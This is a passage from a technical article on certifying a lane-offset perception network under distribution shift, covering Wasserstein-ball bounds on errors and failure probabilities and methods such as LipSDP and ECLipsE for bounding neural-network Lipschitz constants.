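The first term on the right now compares distributions of one-dimensional offsets. If all outputs lie between −1.75 and 1.75 m, Fournier's one-dimensional bound on the average W_1 is 2.42 · 3.5/√N metres, or 0.085 m for 10,000 images and 0.0085 m for a million. A direct calculation reduces the factor of 2.42 to 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues describe a similar step for linear prediction models, where projecting the data onto one dimension restores the N^(−1/2) rate.

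The slower rate in image space comes with a stronger guarantee. A ball of image distributions that contains P with high probability gives valid bounds for every network and every cost function at once, including those an engineer chooses after looking at the test images. This would be useful if the same images were used for both training and testing. An engineer who tests one finished network on fresh images does not need it, so from here on ε refers only to the shift W_p(P, Q), and the sampling error is a separate term at the output.

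### Distances between images

To set the size of the shift, the engineer has to choose a change that the guarantee should cover and calculate how far that change moves an image.

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with its 150,528 numbers scaled to run from 0 to 1. Raising every number by 0.02 makes the image very slightly brighter, by about five steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The Euclidean distance between the old and new images is

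0.02 × √150,528 ≈ 7.8.

If every image in P becomes brighter by this amount and no pixel value exceeds 1, then W_p(P, Q) is 7.8 for every p, including p = ∞. Moving each image to its brighter version is a transport plan in which all mass travels 7.8. No plan can have a lower average distance, because the means of the two distributions are 7.8 apart.

Some much more serious changes have the same Euclidean norm as this change. Altering each of the 300 numbers in a 10-by-10-pixel patch by 0.45 also moves the image by 7.8, and could erase part of a lane marking. A W_∞ ball just large enough to include the slight brightening therefore also contains distributions in which every image has a damaged marking.

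The distance also depends on the resolution and the norm. At 1280 by 720 pixels, the same change in brightness is a shift of 33 in the Euclidean norm. In the maximum norm it is 0.02 at any resolution, and the sum of the absolute changes is about 3,000 for the smaller image.

If the images filled a 20-dimensional ball of diameter 100, the average W_1 sampling error with a million images would be at least about 24, three times the shift from the change in brightness. Multiplied by L, this error would make up most of the output radius.

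### What the output radius guarantees

The planner's designer cares about the error in each reading, which is the reading minus the car's true offset from the centre of the lane. Brightness, shadows and rain change the image but not the car's position, so for these shifts we can use transport plans that pair only images with the same true offset. Within each pair, the error changes by exactly as much as the reading. If ε is the transport cost of such a plan, r = Lε therefore also bounds the distance between the two distributions of errors.

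A bound on the average cost follows most directly. Suppose the cost of an error is a function with Lipschitz constant K. Under the optimal coupling, costs differ on average by at most K times the average difference between errors, so

average cost in use ≤ average cost in testing + K · r.

This holds for every p, because W_1 is never larger than W_p. For the absolute error, K is 1, so a mean error of 0.12 m in testing and a radius of 0.1 m guarantee a mean error of at most 0.22 m in use.

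Kuhn and colleagues apply the same inequality to the loss as a function of the input. The average loss under the worst distribution in a W_1 ball of radius ε is at most the average loss on the data plus ε times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Training a model to minimise this sum is called Lipschitz regularization. The bound is exact when the loss is convex in the input and inputs can take any value. Neither condition holds for a deep network with images as inputs, so the sum can overstate the worst case. The sum can also be hard to compute, since finding the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for some convex losses.

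Kuhn and colleagues show that, for p greater than 1 and a smooth loss, the worst-case increase for a very small ε depends on an average of the slopes at the data points. The steepest slope anywhere in the input space then matters much less. This approximation gives no guarantee at a fixed radius such as 7.8, where images can move to regions with different slopes.

Squared errors have no finite K, because the square becomes steeper without limit, but W_2 handles them well. A more general bound by Kuhn and colleagues, which adds a term for the slope of the cost and one for its curvature, reduces in this case to

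root-mean-square error in use ≤ root-mean-square error in testing + r.

Averages can hide rare large errors. Ernst and colleagues extend their sensitivity results to coherent risk measures, which include the average of the worst 1% of costs. The order p matters here because a lower p lets a small share of the errors move farther. The average of the worst 1% of absolute errors can rise by 100r for W_1, 10r for W_2 and only r for W_∞.

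### The probability of a failure

Let A be a set of unsafe errors, for example all errors of at least 1 m in either direction. Let A_δ be the set of all errors within a distance δ of A. For δ = 0.5 m, it contains the errors of at least 0.5 m. The probability of an unsafe error in use then satisfies

Pr_use(A) ≤ Pr_test(A_δ) + (r/δ)^p.

To prove this, we draw a pair (u, v) from the optimal coupling of the two error distributions, where u is an error in testing and v an error in use. If v is in A, then either u is within δ of v and so belongs to A_δ, or u and v are more than δ apart. The first case has probability at most Pr_test(A_δ). The average of |u − v|^p is at most r^p, so by Markov's inequality the second case has probability at most r^p/δ^p.

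For W_∞, the second term is zero as long as r ≤ δ, because no error then moves by more than δ.

The inequality holds for every δ, so the engineer can choose the one that gives the lowest total. Suppose the W_2 radius is 0.05 m and the network's errors reached 0.75 m in 0.1% of the tests, 0.5 m in 0.5% and 0.25 m in 4%:

| δ | Errors in A_δ during testing | (r/δ)² | Bound on unsafe errors in use |
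|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.1% | 4% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 m | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.75 m | 4% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

Pr_test(A_δ) is a single probability, so sampling error matters little. If none of 10,000 independent test images produces an error of 0.5 m or more, the probability of such an error is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, whatever the dimension of the images. This also avoids the problem with day and night images, because the calculation does not use the W_∞ distance between a sample and its distribution.

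In general, the second term cannot be made smaller. A W_1 ball of radius 0.005 m contains distributions in which 1% of the errors have moved by 0.5 m. If these errors were at the edge of A_δ in testing, they are now unsafe.

### When the output range makes the bound vacuous

If the network's readings always lie between −1.75 and 1.75 m, two distributions of readings are never more than 3.5 m apart. An output ball with a radius of 3.5 m therefore contains every possible distribution, which makes the bound vacuous.

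The guarantee can become vacuous at a smaller radius. On an interval, the distribution farthest from the centre of the ball always has all its mass at one end of the interval. If all the readings in testing were 0, the farthest distribution is 1.75 m away, so a ball with a radius of at least 1.75 m contains every distribution on the interval.

The bound on failures stops being useful earlier, once r reaches δ. The term (r/δ)^p is then at least 1 for every finite p, and no probability exceeds 1. A designer who wants to allow for a 0.5 m margin therefore needs a radius well below 0.5 m for W_1 and W_2, even though the readings can vary by 3.5 m.

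### The largest tolerable constant

Suppose the designer accepts an added failure probability of α. Then (Lε/δ)^p may be at most α, which gives

L ≤ α^(1/p) · δ/ε.

With δ = 0.5 m, α = 0.01 and the slight brightening of a 224-by-224 image as the shift, so that ε = 7.8, the limits are:

| Distance | Largest output radius | Largest L, in metres per unit of image distance |
|---|---|---|
| W_1 | 0.005 m | 0.00064 |
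| W_2 | 0.05 m | 0.0064 |
| W_∞ | 0.5 m | 0.064 |

The limit for W_1 is so low that a network meeting it would be of little use, because the task itself requires a larger L. No two images are more than 388 units apart, which is the distance between a completely black image and a completely white one. With L = 0.00064, the readings for any two images differ by at most 0.25 m, so the network could not report offsets across a whole lane.

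A constant of 1 is much too large for all three distances. It gives an output radius of 7.8 m, more than twice the full range of the readings. This is because an image moves by one unit if every number in it changes by 0.0026, about two-thirds of a step on the scale from 0 to 255, and L = 1 allows the reading to change by a metre in response. For the guarantee to hold with L = 1, the W_1 radius of the input ball could be at most 0.005. This would cover a change of one step in a single number of every image, but not in two numbers. Even for W_∞, where the input radius could be 0.5, the ball would cover a uniform change in brightness of at most a third of a step.

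The constant of the lane network with the larger images is also too large. The guard rail's shadow showed that L is at least 0.01 metres per unit. At 1280 by 720 pixels, the slight brightening is a shift of 33, so the output radius is at least 0.33 m. With δ = 0.5 m, the added failure probability is then at least 67% for W_1 and 44% for W_2. For W_∞ it could be zero if no other pair of images requires an L above 0.015. Whether this is realistic depends on the bounds on the constants of actual networks.

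The limit for W_∞ is 100 times the limit for W_1 because the engineer has assumed that no image moves by more than 7.8. An engineer who knows only the average shift cannot use the higher limit.

An assumption between these two is often easier to defend. Suppose at least 99% of the images move by at most 7.8, and the rest can move by any amount, perhaps because of glare or a dirty lens. If L is at most 0.064, the errors on the 99% move by at most 0.5 m, so the coupling argument again gives an added failure probability of at most 0.01. The constant can be as large as for W_∞, even though this assumption is weaker.

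### Changing the units or the norm

Rescaling the images does not change the product Lε, because L is multiplied by the same factor that ε is divided by. If we divide the Euclidean distance by 388, so that black and white images are one unit apart, the shift is 0.02 and the limits become 0.25, 2.5 and 25 metres per unit. A network with L = 1 in these new units would satisfy two of the three limits, but a network that had L = 1 in the old units now has L = 388.

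A different norm can change the product, because it changes which images are close together. For the uniform change in brightness, the maximum norm never gives a larger bound than the Euclidean norm, and it can give a much smaller one. Suppose the reading is a weighted sum that depends equally on 300 of the 150,528 numbers. The Lipschitz constant for the maximum norm is then √300 ≈ 17 times the Euclidean one, but the shift is 388 times smaller when measured in the maximum norm, so the output radius is 22 times smaller. For a change in one number, the shift is the same in both norms, and the maximum norm gives a bound 17 times larger. An engineer can therefore choose the norm to suit the shift the guarantee should cover.

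Ernst and colleagues face a similar choice in their study of diffusion equations with random coefficients. They measure the distance between two coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which suits coefficients whose logarithm has a normal distribution. If the logarithms lie between −R and R, changing from the ordinary scale to this one multiplies the constant in their bound by e^R, even though the inputs and the equation stay the same.

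### Distance in a generator's latent space

A generator is a function g that turns a short list of numbers z, the latent variables, into an image. An engineer can describe the shift as a change in the distribution of z and measure ε in the latent space. The module is then the composition f(g(z)), which needs its own Lipschitz constant.

Suppose z consists of the car's true offset and the overall brightness, and the network's error rises by 0.2 m per unit of brightness and does not depend on the offset. The error then has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 in the latent space. The slight brightening is a latent shift of 0.02, so the output radius is 0.004 m, which is below all three limits on r, including the 0.005 m for W_1. In pixel space, the same network would need a constant of at most 0.00064 for the same guarantee.

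The improvement depends on bounding f(g(z)) as a single function instead of multiplying separate constants for f and g. A one-unit change in brightness moves the image by 388, so the constant of g is at least 388. Multiplying the two constants by a latent shift of 0.02 therefore again gives at least 7.8 times the constant of f. Multiplying the constants assumes that f reacts to brightness as strongly as to the image change that affects it most.

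In *Dynamics of data-driven ambiguity sets for hyperbolic conservation laws with uncertain inputs*, Boso, Boskos and colleagues (2020) use a low-dimensional space in this way for equations that can describe, for example, traffic density on a highway. They assume that a few random parameters determine the initial density along the road and the density at its entrance over time. They calculate a radius in the parameter space from N samples, then multiply it by the Lipschitz constant of the map from the parameters to the density at each point. The sampling error therefore depends on the number of parameters, even though the density has a value at every point of the road. The number of latent variables has the same role for images, because the images from a generator cannot have a higher intrinsic dimension than its latent space.

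Boso and colleagues know the map from parameters to densities and assume that it is exact. An image generator only approximates the images from a real camera, and the guarantee has to account for the difference. Suppose the test distribution lies within a pixel distance η₁ of a distribution that the generator can produce, and the distribution in use lies within η₂ of another. If M is the Lipschitz constant of f(g(z)) and ε_z the latent distance between the two generated distributions, the triangle inequality gives an output radius of

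r = M · ε_z + L · (η₁ + η₂).

The second term again contains the pixel-space constant L. If η₁ and η₂ are both 4, which is about the distance an image moves when every number in it changes by 0.01, even L = 0.01 adds 0.08 m, more than W_1 and W_2 allow. Sensor noise need not contribute to η₁ and η₂ if its distribution stays the same, because the module can include it as internal randomness. Shadows, road works or snow that the generator cannot produce do contribute, and the engineer has to estimate the size of their effect in pixel space.

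## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a whole network

The lane network's Lipschitz constant is at least 0.01 metres per unit, and the W_∞ guarantee against a slight brightening requires an upper bound of at most 0.015. The engineer's upper bound can therefore exceed the true constant by at most 50%. Testing more pairs of images can only raise the lower bound, so an upper bound has to come from the network's weights.

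### The product bound

If one function magnifies distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together magnify them by at most L₁L₂. Multiplying the constants of a network's linear layers and of its activation functions, such as ReLU, gives the product bound. For K linear layers with ReLU between them, it is

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W.

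The bound takes little computation. The power method estimates ‖W‖ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) point out in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that automatic differentiation can do these multiplications without writing out the huge matrix of a convolutional layer. The method approaches ‖W‖ from below, so a rigorous bound needs a small margin added to the estimate.

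The product bound also includes the Lipschitz constant of each activation function. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) correct two of these constants in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Earlier papers gave both as 1, but the constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 instead of 1/4 makes the product bound about a million times larger.

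The product bound can be 100 times too large even for a network with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs. Let f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x), with W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10). The first input is multiplied by 10 and then by 0.1, the second by 0.1 and then by 10. ReLU commutes with multiplication by a positive number, so f(x) = (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)). The true constant is therefore 1, while the product bound is 10 × 10 = 100. The bound would be exact only if W₁ and W₂ stretched most in the same direction, but here those directions are perpendicular.

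Scaman and Virmaux estimated this effect for wide networks in which each matrix stretches one direction far more than all others. If these directions are random, each ReLU layer passes on at most about 1/π of the stretch, whichever neurons are active. Five linear layers have four ReLU layers between them, so the product bound is too large by a factor of about π⁴ ≈ 97. Training does not produce random directions, and real matrices rarely have a single dominant one, so this factor is close to the largest improvement any method could get by correcting the misalignment.

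The product bound can also be loose when the ReLUs cannot all be active at once. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weight matrices are a column (1, −1) and a row (1, 1), each with norm √2, so the product bound is 2. These norms include the weights of both neurons, but at most one neuron is active at any x.

In extreme cases, a neuron is never active. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)), which is zero for every x although its product bound is a million.

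Biases, the fixed numbers that a layer adds after multiplying by W, determine when each neuron is active. Kuang and colleagues consider d neurons that each receive x plus a bias and whose outputs the next layer adds with alternating signs. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel and the constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the half of the neurons with bias 1 are active for x between −1 and 1. Their outputs all have the same sign in the sum, so the constant is d/2. The weights are the same in both cases, so any method that ignores biases must return at least d/2 for both, and the product bound returns d.

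### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network is linear on any region of inputs where the set of active neurons stays the same. For a network with one hidden layer, the Jacobian on such a region is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ‖W₂DW₁‖ over all patterns D that inputs can produce. A network with 100 hidden neurons can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ of these patterns.

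Scaman and Virmaux proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the Lipschitz constant exactly for every network, even with a single hidden layer. They start from the NP-hard problem of maximising (h₁·σ)² + … + (h_n·σ)² over vectors σ with entries between 0 and 1, where h₁, …, h_n are n given linearly independent vectors. This objective is convex, so it has a maximum at a σ whose entries are all 0 or 1. They then build a network with n inputs, n hidden neurons and one output, where the columns of W₁ are h₁, …, h_n and W₂ is a row of ones. When the neurons have activity pattern σ, the gradient of the output is (h₁·σ, …, h_n·σ), and its squared length is the objective. Every pattern occurs for some input because W₁ is invertible, so the square of the network's Lipschitz constant equals the maximum of the objective.

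Kuang and colleagues list several exact methods, including mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound search, but the running time of these methods can grow exponentially with network size. For larger networks, the practical aim is an upper bound tighter than the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds.

### How LipSDP works

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) introduced LipSDP, the best-known such method, in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. LipSDP replaces each activation function with an inequality that the function satisfies, then searches for a bound that holds whenever the inequalities do.

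The inequality comes from the slope. Between any two points, the output of ReLU changes by at least 0 and at most 1 times the change in its input. (Fazlyab and colleagues allow any slope limits α and β.) If the input of neuron i changes by v_i and its output by u_i, then u_i lies between 0 and v_i, which we can write as

u_i (v_i − u_i) ≥ 0.

This contains more information than the Lipschitz constant of ReLU, which would also allow the output to fall when the input rises.

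For a network with one hidden layer, let d be the difference between two inputs. The neurons' inputs then differ by v = W₁d, their outputs by some u, and the network's outputs by W₂u. We want the smallest ρ for which ‖W₂u‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² always holds, since √ρ is then an upper bound on L. It is enough to find non-negative numbers λ_i, called multipliers, such that

ρ‖d‖² − ‖W₂u‖² ≥ 2 Σ λ_i u_i (v_i − u_i) for all d and u.

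For every u that the network can produce, the right side is at least zero, and so the left side is too.

Both sides are quadratic in d and u. The condition therefore says that the matrix

[ ρI, −W₁ᵀΛ ; −ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂ ]

is positive semidefinite, meaning that its quadratic form is never negative. The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The entries depend linearly on ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which standard solvers exist.

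In the two-neuron example, the matrix splits into one condition per neuron. For a neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, the condition is

ρ (2λ − b²) ≥ a²λ².

The best multiplier is λ = b², which gives ρ = a²b². The first neuron has a = 10 and b = 0.1, so λ = 0.01 and ρ = 1. The second has a = 0.1 and b = 10, so λ = 100 and again ρ = 1. With one multiplier per neuron, LipSDP finds the exact constant.

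A variant that needs less computation uses a single multiplier λ for the whole layer. The second neuron requires λ to be more than 50, although the ideal value for the first is 0.01. The best compromise is λ = 50.005, which gives a ρ of about 2,500 and a bound on L of about 50. The product bound corresponds to λ = 100 and ρ = 10,000, which also satisfy the matrix inequality. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, note that multipliers matching the product bound exist at any depth, so LipSDP's optimal bound is never worse than the product bound.

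Separate multipliers help here because of how ReLU scales. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. In the example, using 10 for the first neuron and 0.1 for the second turns both matrices into the identity and lowers the product bound to 1. Kuang and colleagues show that rescaling in the opposite direction can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large. The LipSDP bound with one multiplier per neuron does not depend on the scaling, since the multipliers can compensate for it.

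LipSDP also gives the exact constant for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), because the slope inequalities prevent the two outputs from rising together. But for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, it gives 2 instead of 1. The inequalities involve only changes in the neurons' inputs and outputs, so they allow both neurons to have slope 1 at once, although no x makes both active.

### Multipliers that gave false bounds

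Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more accurate version with a multiplier for every pair of neurons. For neurons 1 and 2, it uses the additional inequality

(u₁ − u₂) · ((v₁ − v₂) − (u₁ − u₂)) ≥ 0.

This inequality is false. A counterexample is f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x + 2) as x rises from −1 to 0. The first neuron's input changes by 1 and its output by 0, while the second neuron's input and output both change by 2. The left side is then (−2) · (−1 + 2) = −2. The slope condition applies to the change between two points on the same curve. The differences between these neurons' changes need not satisfy it because the neurons start at different points of the ReLU.

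The mistake leads to false guarantees. With a single pair multiplier of 1, the matrix inequality holds for ρ = 1, which would mean that f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but its slope between −1 and 0 is −2. A diagonal Λ, which has one multiplier per neuron, gives a bound of 2, the true constant of f. Patricia Pauli and colleagues reported counterexamples to the pair version, and ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, avoid the error by allowing only diagonal Λ. A bound that is too low makes the output ball too small, so an engineer should check which version a software package uses.

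### Larger networks

For a deeper network, LipSDP uses one matrix with a row for every input and every hidden neuron. Computing time rises steeply with the size of this matrix. When Fazlyab and colleagues doubled a single hidden layer from 1,500 to 3,000 neurons, the time rose about ninefold, from 82 to 735 seconds.

They reached 50,000 hidden neurons by cutting a network of 500 layers into pieces of five layers, bounding each piece and multiplying the results. This took about 12 minutes with one multiplier per neuron and 4 minutes with one per layer, on a computer with nine processor cores and 16 GB of memory. However, multiplying the bounds of the hundred pieces reintroduces the looseness of the product bound wherever two pieces meet.

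*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) avoids this loss by replacing the large LipSDP constraint with several smaller ones that are together equivalent to it. This is possible because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so most blocks of the LipSDP matrix are zero.

Xu and Sivaranjani, in *ECLipsE*, instead work through the layers in order. The product bound carries forward only the greatest length that a change can have. ECLipsE carries forward a matrix, which describes an ellipsoid that contains every possible change. In the two-neuron example, an input change of length 1 becomes a change u after the ReLU with

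0.01u₁² + 100u₂² ≤ 1,

an ellipse that extends 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in the other. W₂ shrinks the long axis to 1 and stretches the short one to 1, so the bound is again exact. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the memory that ECLipsE needs does not grow with depth. (*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adapts the method to a limited region of inputs.)

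Some methods need no solver. ECLipsE-Fast sets one multiplier per layer by formula and gives a bound of 70.7 for the example. Syed and Hu derive several similar formulas. One of them, ECLipsE-GC, sets a separate multiplier for each neuron from the sum of the absolute values in a matrix row, and gives a bound of exactly 1 for the same example.

*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes loop transformation as intermediate between the product bound and LipSDP. The method splits ReLU(v) into v/2 and |v|/2. The linear halves combine into ½W₂W₁, which has norm 0.5. The |v|/2 terms have Lipschitz constant ½ and contribute half of the product bound, or 50, so the total bound is 50.5.

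| Method | Bound for the example (true constant 1) |
|---|---|
| Product bound | 100 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 70.7 |
| Loop transformation | 50.5 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier for the layer | 50.0 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 1 |
| ECLipsE-GC | 1 |

The order can differ for other networks. Syed and Hu tested random networks with up to 100 layers of 160 neurons, and ECLipsE-GC gave the smallest bounds for the deep ones. For 100 layers of 100 neurons, its bound was 67.6, against 74.6 for ECLipsE-Fast. On a three-layer classifier with 400 neurons per layer, it gave the largest bound of the five formulas they compared, at 21.4 against 19.9 for ECLipsE-Fast and 18.9 for the best. Since all these bounds are valid, an engineer can compute them all and use the smallest.

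Width is a greater obstacle than depth for camera images. Suppose the first layer of a convolutional network turns a 224-by-224 image into 64 channels of 112 by 112 numbers. It then has 802,816 neurons, and a full matrix with one row and one column per neuron takes up 5.2 terabytes. The product bound needs no such matrix, but a method that stores even one at a time cannot run on ordinary hardware unless it exploits the repetitive structure of convolutions.

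All these constants are for Euclidean norms. Fazlyab and colleagues convert them to other norms with a general inequality, which multiplies the constant by 388 for the maximum norm on a 224-by-224 image. A uniform change in brightness is 388 times smaller in the maximum norm than in the Euclidean norm, so the conversion exactly cancels the benefit of the smaller shift. To benefit from the maximum norm, the engineer has to bound the constant for that norm directly. The product bound allows this if ‖W‖ is replaced by the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W.

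### How loose the bounds are in practice

Researchers measure how loose an upper bound is by comparing it with the steepest gradient they can find, which is a lower bound on L. Scaman and Virmaux trained fully connected networks on a function of two inputs, for which a grid search finds nearly the true constant. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and used simulated annealing, a randomised search, to find steep gradients.

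| Layers | Fully connected: product bound | Steepest gradient | Ratio | Convolutional: product bound | Steepest gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 5 | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 | 790 | 22.2 | 36 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 | 12,141 | 43.6 | 278 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 4.5 million | 107.8 | 42,000 |

Annealing probably missed the steepest points of the convolutional networks, because on the ten-layer fully connected network it found only 5.8 where the grid search found 17.1. But an error of this size would not change the conclusion for the deeper networks. The steepest gradient at the training points of the same fully connected network was 10.0, so sampling gradients only at data points can also substantially underestimate the true constant.

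Their improved method, SeqLip, maximises over the possible slopes of each activation layer separately. It reduced the bound for the ten-layer fully connected network by a factor of 7.8, but the bound was still 144 times too large. For AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs, the product bound was 36 million and SeqLip gave 5.5 million. For large layers, SeqLip uses an approximate search that can stop short of the maximum, so the 5.5 million figure is not a guaranteed bound. Scaman and Virmaux did not determine how far either number is from the true constant.

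If the lane network's true constant were 0.01 and its product bound were 278 times as large, using the bound would give an output radius of 92 m for the slight brightening, on a road where readings span 3.5 m.

Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP gave tighter bounds than SeqLip on MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers, and concluded that the true constants were close to ‖W_K · … · W₁‖. They treated this norm as a lower bound on L, which is not always true for ReLU networks. For example, the norm is 2 for the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose Lipschitz constant is 1. The results therefore do not show how far the LipSDP bounds are above the true constants.

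In the same experiments, two methods that train networks to resist small, deliberately harmful input changes gave lower LipSDP bounds than ordinary training. Stronger settings lowered the bounds further but eventually reduced accuracy too. Networks with leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, had larger bounds than ReLU networks with the same accuracy.

More recent measurements on shallow networks look better. Kuang and colleagues trained a three-layer MNIST classifier with 100 neurons in each hidden layer:

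| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – |
| Product bound after rescaling neurons | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

Choosing good scales for the neurons gave more than half of the improvement in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues report that the rescaled product nearly matched the semidefinite methods for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts each weight's step size separately.

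These results compare upper bounds with one another, so they do not show how far the best one lies above the true constant. The product bound exceeds the ECLipsE bound by a factor of 1.5, which alone would use up everything the lane network can afford. (Networks built to have a small constant can largely avoid the problem.)

### Attention

Some components have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Dot-product attention, the central component of transformer networks, is one of them. A transformer represents an image as a list of vectors called tokens, typically one for each patch of the image. In the standard formula, which Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, also use, attention replaces token x_i with

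y_i = V Σ_j w_ij x_j,

where the weights w_ij are positive, add up to 1 over j, and are proportional to exp(x_jᵀAx_i). Training determines the matrices V and A.

For three scalar tokens 0, s and −s, with V = A = 1, the first output is the average of the tokens, 0. If the first token moves slightly away from zero, the weights shift towards the token with the same sign, and the output changes at a rate of 2s²/3 + 1/3. This rate is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all s.

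On bounded inputs, the constant is finite. Suppose no token is longer than R and every token moves by at most η. The movement changes the weighted average directly by at most η. It also changes the weights, through x_i and through the other tokens, and each of these two effects moves the average by at most R²‖A‖η. Each output token therefore moves by at most

‖V‖ · (1 + 2R²‖A‖) · η.

The bound does not depend on the number of tokens n, because it measures a change by the token that moves farthest. With the Euclidean norm over the whole list of tokens, the same calculation gives

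L ≤ ‖V‖ · (√n · (1 + R²‖A‖) + R²‖A‖).

The factor √n appears because many tokens can have most of their weight on the same token. If that token moves, all n outputs move with it, and the Euclidean length of the total change is √n times that of the change in a single output.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts from each token the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a trained factor and adds a trained number. For the token (t, −t) with t > 0, the standard deviation is t, so the normalized token is always (1, −1). Exchanging the two entries moves the input by 2√2 · t and the normalized token by 2√2, a magnification of 1/t. This grows without bound as t approaches zero, so there is again no finite Lipschitz constant.

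Software avoids division by zero by adding a small number to the variance before taking the square root. With a typical value of 10⁻⁵ and trained factors of 1, the Lipschitz constant is 1/√10⁻⁵ ≈ 316. This constant is finite, but a token with almost equal entries does reach this magnification.

Attention that directly follows normalization has bounded inputs, even if the network's own inputs are unbounded. Kan and colleagues state that normalized tokens always lie on an ellipsoid. With trained factors of 1 and no added numbers, the ellipsoid is a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of entries per token. The small number in the denominator can only shorten the tokens, so the attention bound can use R = √d in this case.

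The resulting constants are still very large. Consider a transformer that cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches and represents each as 768 numbers, with ‖V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖ = 1/8. Then R²‖A‖ = 96, and the Euclidean bound for one attention layer is 14 × 97 + 96 = 1,454. Multiplying by 316 for the normalization gives about 460,000. Transformers add the attention output to the original tokens, which raises the constant by at most 1. The product bound for twelve such layers is about 10⁶⁸, excluding the feed-forward layers between them.

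If the engineer could show that the entries of every token have a standard deviation of at least 0.5, the Lipschitz constant of normalization would fall from 316 to 2. That lower bound might fail for a uniformly grey image even if it holds for ordinary road images, so the smaller constant would apply only on part of the input space.

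## Computing the constant on a region, layer by layer

A local Lipschitz constant applies only to pairs of inputs inside a stated region, such as a ball around one camera image. It never exceeds the global constant and can be many orders of magnitude smaller. Several methods give guaranteed upper bounds on it, but their advantage over global bounds shrinks quickly as the region grows.

### Why a smaller region helps

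Luo and colleagues explain that the Lipschitz constant on a convex region equals the largest norm of the network's Jacobian there. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian depends on which neurons are active, and the region limits which combinations of neurons can be active.

A neuron's pre-activation is the input to its ReLU. If it is negative throughout the region, the neuron is off and its output stays at zero. If it is positive throughout, the neuron is on and acts as a linear function. Only undecided neurons, whose pre-activation can have either sign, make the Jacobian uncertain.

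The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(x − 2) has a global constant of 4, because both neurons are on when x is above 2. LipSDP gives exactly 4, and the product bound is √2 · √10 ≈ 4.5. On the ball of radius 1 around 0.5, x runs from −0.5 to 1.5. The second neuron's input is then between −2.5 and −0.5, so it is off throughout. Only ReLU(x) remains, and the local constant is 1.

The bias of −2 keeps the second neuron off. LipSDP ignores biases, so it cannot detect this. If the radius grows beyond 1.5, the second neuron can turn on and the local constant jumps from 1 to 4.

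Restricting the input to a region narrows the range of possible slopes for smooth activation functions. The slope of tanh at pre-activation v is 1 − tanh²(v), which can be anything between 0 and 1. If v lies between 2 and 3, the slope lies between 0.01 and 0.07.

### From one layer to the next

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, by Xu and Sivaranjani, uses these narrower slope limits in a sequence of small problems. Like ECLipsE, it passes the matrix of an ellipsoid, M, from layer to layer. If two inputs in the region differ by d, the change u in a layer's outputs satisfies uᵀMu ≤ ‖d‖². The steps are:

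1. Choose a centre z and a Euclidean radius δ for the ball of inputs, and set M to the identity matrix.
2. Bound the sensitivity of each neuron in the next layer. If w is the row of weights that leads to the neuron, its pre-activation has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(wM⁻¹wᵀ) with respect to the network's input. In the first layer, this is simply the length of w.
3. Run z through the network to find the pre-activation at the centre. Adding and subtracting δ times the constant from step 2 gives a range that holds for the whole ball.
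4. Find the smallest and largest slope of the activation function on this range.
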